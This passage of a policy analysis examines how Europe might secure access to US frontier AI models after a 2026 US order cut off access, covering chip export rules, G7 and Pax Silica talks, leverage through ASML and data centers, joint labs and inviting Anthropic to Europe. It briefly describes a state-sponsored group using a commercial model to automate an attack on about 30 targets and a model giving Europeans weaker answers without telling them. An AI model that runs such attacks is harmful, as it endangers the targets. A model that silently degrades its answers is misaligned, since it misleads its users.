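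Losing access to new US chips would affect Europe more slowly than losing access to a closed US model. The US order of June 2026 cut off Europeans' access to Fable 5 in an evening. If the US banned chip exports, chips already installed in Europe would keep running for years, so European governments would have time to respond, even if they had few good alternatives.

A new US rule on advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says it wants to stop companies from getting around restrictions on American chips by renting them remotely in third countries. The rule mainly targets Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant"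 computing to companies headquartered in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, Commerce's measure of chip power. Each chip that trained Apertus counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that work as one. The rule also covers a change of use, so a Dutch operator that bought its chips for European customers might need a license before renting a large share of them to a Chinese firm. Centers that already serve such customers above the limit have until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or face possible export restrictions.

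The rule changes very little for a gigafactory that serves European researchers and ministries. It extends country-wide license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, none of them in Europe. It also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip sales to 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Poland and Portugal, but which Commerce had already stopped enforcing. The cancellation also removes the special export category for the weights of advanced AI models. This gives no protection against another order like the one in June, which didn't rely on that category.

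The rule shows how far US control follows a chip after its sale. A European company can own the chips, the building and the power supply and still need the US government's permission to take on a customer. Today that concerns Chinese customers, about whom many European governments share American worries. The legal technique is not limited to them, however, and a later administration could use it against customers Europeans want to serve. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers the limit and the way the rule adds up linked sites to be key points for industry to contest.

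### Britain's plan for a sovereign model

In June 2026 a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would help design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model," according to RUSI. All three are large defense suppliers that know what a ministry needs on a classified network. None is known for training large language models, and Thales UK belongs to a French group, so it is unclear what "fully sovereign" means here.

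The plan's use of the word "frontier" is harder to justify. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the type used to train the Swiss model Apertus. At the speed the Swiss achieved, it could repeat their largest training run in a little over two months. Training a model with 10^26 calculations, a scale that US labs had passed by 2025, would occupy the whole machine for almost three years. The companies could rent or build more computing power, but the plan would then cost billions of pounds. A defense model that starts from an existing open-weight one and runs entirely under British control is much more realistic. It could be sovereign in the sense that matters most to an army, because nobody abroad could switch it off or change what it refuses to do.

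### Is a model some months behind good enough?

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, though RUSI notes that the evidence for the size of this gap is disputed. Supporters of public and open models argue that the gap hardly matters for most government work, which consists of summarizing, translating, drafting and searching. A model that was among the best a year ago can still do these jobs. A ministry can run an open-weight model on its own servers for as long as it likes, and its documents stay there.

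The case of Ticino's migration office supports this view. An engineer at Artificialy, a local company that builds services on Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best US models at launch. The canton uses Apertus anyway, because good translation and control of personal data matter more to the office than general ability.

Some office tasks leave less room for error. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 clearly better than the first but still behind commercial models on what it considers most important, whether the sources support every part of an answer. It has not yet used Apertus for clients. People who make the argument also tend to conflate two kinds of model. The open-weight models that are only months behind are very large, like Mistral's Large 4, and need expensive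 servers. Those that a small administration can run easily are often further behind. A ministry should ask how well the model it can afford to run handles its own documents.

Cyber defense is the strongest objection to the "good enough" argument, because a defender's model is less useful if the attacker has a better one. A summary is just as good if a better model exists elsewhere, but a search for software flaws is worth much less if an attacker's model finds flaws that the defender's can't. Defenders without access to Mythos Preview, for example, couldn't know which of the flaws it had found affected their own systems. RUSI notes that the best closed models are still better at the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw, although some open models are now close to them on cybersecurity tests.

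How much defenders lose by not having restricted models depends on the attacker. Ordinary criminals mostly can't get these models either, so a defender with a good open-weight model is roughly level with them and also has the source code. A foreign intelligence service with its own advanced model could have an advantage over that defender. Yet one of the best-documented cases, which Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, involved a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Much of the group's work went into building custom software around the model. RUSI therefore worries that attention to frontier models distracts governments from basic measures such as secure logins and protection against phishing.

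Most public bodies don't need to search for security flaws themselves. When ENISA or a national cybersecurity agency finds a flaw in widely used software and the vendor repairs it, a town hall gets the fix through an ordinary update, whichever AI model its staff use. But no vendor will check the software that governments commission for themselves, such as tax and benefits systems. A national agency with access to a frontier model could examine those systems for the ministries, so a country might need that access for only a few dozen specialists.

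## Bargaining with Washington or reducing the dependence

A European agency that wants a frontier model for cyber defense needs a US company willing to supply it and, since June 2026, a US government that doesn't object. European governments can ask Washington for a promise of access, use their own assets as leverage, join forces with other countries, or try to bring a US lab to Europe. Many are trying several of these at once.

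Almost all the proposals aim to guarantee access to frontier models, and few would give a European authority a say over safety limits, such as the power to require a developer to change a refusal or keep a safeguard.

### The "trusted partners" talks

The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, on June 15, three days after the order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced US models. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites a diplomat who said the partners could be countries or companies.

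A country that Washington trusted could decide for itself which of its agencies and hospitals need a model. If Washington instead approved companies one at a time, Europeans would mostly get back what they had before, with US approval added, since Anthropic had already given Mythos to organizations in more than 15 countries.

The talks produced no agreement on access. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described them as exploratory. French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks, but in October Reiners wrote that US controls had only tightened.

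EU leaders presented themselves as reliable customers. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the summit it was in both sides' interest that "our citizens and companies can safely use the best AI models," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that she also praised US moves to make AI firms launch powerful models responsibly. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). This is sensible diplomacy from a weak position, but in these statements neither official asked for a role in setting safeguards.

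The G7 came closest to such a role when its leaders endorsed "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, as Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. If US and European testers used the same methods, a lab would find it harder to dismiss a European finding that a safeguard is weak, but sharing methods would not give anyone a vote on what a model refuses.

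Trusted-partner status could still loosen the limits for those who got it. A European agency admitted to Mythos 5 would meet fewer refusals than one using Fable 5. Anthropic and US officials would decide which agencies to admit, and they could later withdraw that access.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led alliance that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers, and to reduce dependence on China. The EU joined at the State Department on June 23, according to *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*, a commentary from ICLE, a US law-and-economics think tank.

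France had objected to joining, but Reiners reports that it relented after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy US export controls on chip technology, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, mainly wanted guaranteed access to advanced US chips and AI models, but he did not get even an informal promise of it.

Europe did keep its freedom to decide who may buy ASML's machines. But it joined before Washington had promised anything on models, which left it in a weaker position to ask again.

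In November the US tried to widen Pax Silica into a general economic security pact and wanted members to endorse it in San Francisco on November 15. EU countries objected to its vague definitions, its wording on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

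The worry about autonomy matters for safety limits because the AI Act is the main formal authority Europeans have over how US labs manage risk. If an alliance restricted how its members regulate AI, the EU might gain a supply of frontier models but lose that authority.

Washington has tried similar trades before. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* reports that Lutnick hinted the US would lower its 50% tariffs on steel and aluminum only if the EU relaxed its digital rules. In February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told US diplomats to fight other countries' data sovereignty measures (Görgen, 2026, *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty*). Neither case involved access to AI models, but European negotiators should expect model access and digital rules to come up together.

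### Access for NATO allies

Allied militaries face the same dependence. Before NATO's summit in Ankara on July 7 and 8, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was deciding which allies could use models such as Mythos, though the official program would barely mention the issue. US agencies were already using Mythos for cyber defense and espionage. In one government test, the model found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours.

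Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies can have every capability their adversaries have if they move first. Her argument depends on Washington letting them do so. The US has its own reason to share, because allied networks are connected, and an intruder in one country's ministry may get into another country's systems.

NATO can't settle the matter because the Commerce Department and the labs control access. The alliance's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI guide how allied forces use a model but don't affect which requests it refuses.

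### Should countries want their own AI at all?

The US State Department opposes digital sovereignty altogether. Its fullest argument is *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs and the architect of Pax Silica. Helberg imagines forty governments each funding a national champion, all rebuilding last year's technology for markets too small to support one company. He calls the result "synchronized mediocrity." He argues that a country should buy the best technology from trusted partners, build new products on it, and keep what its companies learn from doing so.

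Helberg's example is 5G. The US had no national champion in mobile network equipment, so American companies bought the equipment from allies and focused on the cloud services and software that run on it.

Helberg has a good point about duplication, and Aleph Alpha's retreat from model building in Germany supports it. The 5G comparison is weaker. American operators could choose between competing allied suppliers, and the equipment stood on US soil. Washington also kept out the Chinese supplier Huawei because it feared interference by a foreign government, which is close to what Europeans now fear from the US. Helberg's essay is mainly aimed at the United Nations. It doesn't mention the June order and contains no promise of access.

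Reiners thinks Washington should make that promise in its own interest. He argues that fear of a US "kill switch" pushes Europeans toward local suppliers or cheap Chinese open-weight models, and so damages the American plan for a shared Western AI industry. The administration accepted similar reasoning about China in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia chips to avoid losing the market to Huawei.

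The value of a promise would depend on its legal form. A summit declaration wouldn't bind the Commerce Department in an emergency. An exemption for allies in the export regulations would be firmer, because officials would have to amend a published rule to end it. Even so, a private letter like the one in June could probably override it. Only an act of Congress could reliably prevent another such order.

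Washington could also keep a promise of access while Europeans received a weaker model, perhaps without knowing it, as with Fable 5's early answers about building frontier models. A useful guarantee would therefore give European customers the same version, on the same day and with the same safeguards, as comparable American customers. Europeans would then be treated equally but would still have no part in choosing the safeguards.

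### Chip machines, factories and data centers as leverage

Supporters of leverage expect a promise to hold only if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Anton Leicht, a researcher at the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, proposes that US allies concentrate on industries they are already good at, tie these closely to American AI, and get access to the best models in return. He thinks German voters would accept this more readily than a plan to build German models.

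His *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written in early March after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, explains how a country could use data centers to enforce such a bargain. Suppose a US lab runs its models in Spain under a contract that guarantees access to Spanish agencies. If the lab stops serving them, Spain can shut the data centers, and the lab loses computing power it needs for customers everywhere. Countries that together took offline 10% of the world's capacity for running models would raise prices worldwide, much as oil producers can.

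*Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario by AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, makes a similar argument. It was published on June 11, the day before the US order, and starts from an estimate that Europe controls 5% of the world's AI computing power and the US 80%. In the story, a wave of ransomware hits in 2027, and the organizations that had switched to European AI can't defend themselves. From 2029 Washington rations the best models by country, with most of Europe in the second tier, and in 2031 it demands control of ASML.

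To avoid this, the Europe 2031 scenario proposes letting US companies build data centers in Europe on condition that the sites stay under European jurisdiction and Europeans get guaranteed access. Daan Juijn, one of its co-authors, told Science|Business that he would rather have European-owned data centers but no longer thinks this is feasible (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, 2026).

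Europe could also bargain with access to its market. The *Submission EU Strategic Foresight Report 2026*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests that the EU admit frontier models on conditions such as supply commitments. The AI Act already makes sales conditional on safety duties, so a supply commitment would be a natural addition.

Juijn doubts that the European market will give Europe much influence over US providers. The AI Act relies on those providers wanting to keep their European customers. If computing power becomes scarce and American customers will buy all of it, the providers could leave Europe. If he is right, Europe needs leverage to keep both its access to the models and its say over their safety.

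ASML is Europe's strongest asset because no other company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. It is more useful as a reason for Washington to negotiate than as a threat, since withholding the machines would be slow and clumsy. Machines already installed would keep working, though they need ASML's engineers. Many of those machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, whose help Europe would want. The machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to retaliate. The Dutch government has already tightened controls on ASML's exports to China after US pressure.

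### Does integration give Europe leverage or take it away?

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist prominent in EuroStack, thinks Europe would lose its leverage through deeper integration. Her *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* responds to a later essay by Leicht, which she quotes as saying that allies with manufacturing capacity "can capture a share of AI-driven growth." She replies that the party with more bargaining power takes most of the gains, and that bargaining power depends on having an alternative, which a factory no longer has once it has rebuilt its processes around one supplier's model and cloud.

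Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, adds that such a model would need to read a company's trade secrets, customer contracts and prices to be useful. She compares the plan with Europe's experience of app stores, where two American platforms set the terms for about two million apps. She also argues that no contract can protect Europe for long, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are almost never enforceable.

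She overstates the point about contracts, since courts enforce long-term supply agreements. A bigger problem is that these agreements often excuse a supplier whose own government forbids it to deliver, as Commerce did in June.

The same episode shows the weakness in Leicht's data-center plan, because Anthropic was willing to keep serving Europeans. If Spain had shut Anthropic's data centers in response, it would have punished a company that had no choice and cut off Europeans who still used older Claude models. The plan works better against a lab that breaks its contract for commercial reasons.

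Host countries could still hope that Washington would hesitate before issuing another order, but the prospect of losing allies can influence a decision only if officials consider it. Writing just after the June order, Leicht (2026) concluded in *The Moonshot* that officials had not seriously considered allies, and that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI." He still considers mutual dependence the best available option, though he no longer expects it to work in every case.

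The dispute is largely about whether Europe can rely on open-weight models. Caffarra counts on them as Europe's alternative because the gap with closed models has narrowed. In *Europe 2031*, that option disappears when the US and China ban frontier open-weight models after the ransomware wave. Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, objects that most of the story's assumptions are hidden. It shows what happens if Europe ignores a real danger, but not what Europe would lose by committing to prepare for one that never arrives.

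For now the evidence favors Caffarra on ordinary office work and *Europe 2031* on cyber defense. Factories fall somewhere between, depending on how hard it is to move their systems to another model.

Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* is more optimistic, comparing dependence on US models with two decades of using Google's software. Countries such as South Korea grew rich by adopting foreign technology, while Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports. This is a fair warning against closing the market. The comparison with Google is less convincing, because Europeans never lost Gmail overnight through a Commerce Department order, and ordinary software rarely refuses a lawful request.

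Europe can bargain and prepare an alternative at the same time. An article in Lawfare proposes "AI latency," a term adapted from nuclear strategy, where it describes countries like Japan that have no nuclear weapons but could build them fairly quickly. A European alliance could likewise keep the skills and computing power to deploy open-weight models fast if it lost its US supply. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly recommends enough capacity and portability to keep a choice of supplier, without trying to match the US or China across the board. A ministry with such a fallback could also retrain the model to change what it refuses, which gives the ministry some authority over safety limits as well as supply.

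### Pooling effort with Canada and others

Canada has the same problem as the EU, since the June order treated Canadians as foreigners too. Reiners reports that the EU and Canada want to work together to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to US AI. Companies have already moved in this direction, with Aleph Alpha and Cohere planning to merge.

Canada and Europe could help each other defend their own rules, because a country that regulates AI alone is easier to punish than a group that has agreed to respond together. *Canada and Europe need to build a firewall against US tech coercion*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a think tank close to the German Greens, notes that Canada dropped its digital services tax under US pressure. Washington has also threatened to sanction EU officials over the Digital Services Act.

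*Europe 2031* suggests that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and use their combined position in chips, talent and computing to secure access or "to demand safer, more reliable models." This is one of the few leverage proposals explicitly aimed at influencing safety. But the coalition would first have to agree on what it wanted, because a cybersecurity agency may want fewer refusals from the same model that a consumer regulator wants to restrict.

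Joint ownership of a lab would give governments more authority. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that several countries develop advanced AI together. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Yann Lechelle, who took Scaleway out of Gaia-X, co-wrote the memo.

Leicht's *The Moonshot* estimates that such a lab would cost $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion for about 3 million advanced chips and the data centers to hold them. Each year, that would be about half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the most likely first members. The EU's seven planned gigafactories would hold less than a quarter as many chips. Leicht expects Washington to offer individual countries good terms for leaving, so under his plan members would commit most of their money and infrastructure irrevocably.

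He acknowledges that readers may take his essay as a plan or as proof that the plan is hopeless. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj called it the best thing written on the subject but warned that it risks being "a case for doing nothing."

The lab Leicht proposes would give its member governments a direct channel to influence safety limits. Each would appoint a senior official, a "czar," to tell the lab when it conflicted with policies the government wouldn't give up. He would keep these officials out of technical operations so they don't slow the work, which leaves open who would win a dispute over a particular refusal. The lab would also need American-designed chips, at least at first, so Washington could delay it before it had trained any models.

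### Inviting Anthropic to Europe

The idea of bringing Anthropic to Europe began with the company's fight with the Pentagon. In March, Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman of Germany's Social Democrats, proposed it in a letter to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and von der Leyen, DW reported. Austria made it an official proposal in June, when Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalization, asked Virkkunen to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union," offering legal certainty, capital and market access. He didn't explain how this could be done and accepted that people would doubt it was possible, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*.

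The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) noted that the plan sits awkwardly with EU support for homegrown champions like Mistral. Pröll's letter could mean anything from a local office to a change of nationality, and these would have very different effects:

| Form | What Europe would gain | US powers that would remain | Who would write the limits |
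|---|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary | A local company to contract with | Orders to the US parent, which holds the model | The lab |
| Data centers in Europe with full copies of the models | Equipment that a host state could shut down | Export controls on weights and chips; orders to the parent | The lab |
| European stake in the company | Perhaps a seat on the board | US review of foreign investment; orders to the company | The lab, with some European influence |
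| Full move of headquarters, staff and models | A company based under EU law | Controls on exporting the weights and chips, and perhaps on remote use of US data centers | The lab, within EU law |

Even a full move would need Washington's tolerance. Copying a model's weights from California to Vienna would be an export, so Commerce could require a license before the company left. US sanctions would still bind its American employees wherever they lived.

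A relocated Anthropic would also need American computing power. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht counted about a million chips coming online for the company at a single Amazon project, compared with roughly 57,000 in all the EU's public supercomputers. He expected Washington to block Anthropic's use of US data centers if the company tried to leave. That looks likely after the June order, which treated remote use as an export.

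Leicht also warned against making the offer in public, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the US stock market and would have to reject a public invitation loudly to avoid further retaliation. Austria published its letter anyway. Leicht prefers that allies quietly ask US labs what would persuade them to expand abroad, and keep Washington informed so that it doesn't see the plan as an attempt to poach the labs.

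Moving its headquarters to Europe wouldn't by itself make Anthropic more accommodating to European governments. The company would still train Claude and write its constitution, and the AI Office can already regulate it as a provider. Even if Anthropic were based in Vienna, a European defense ministry that wanted Claude for fully autonomous weapons should expect the same refusal the Pentagon got.
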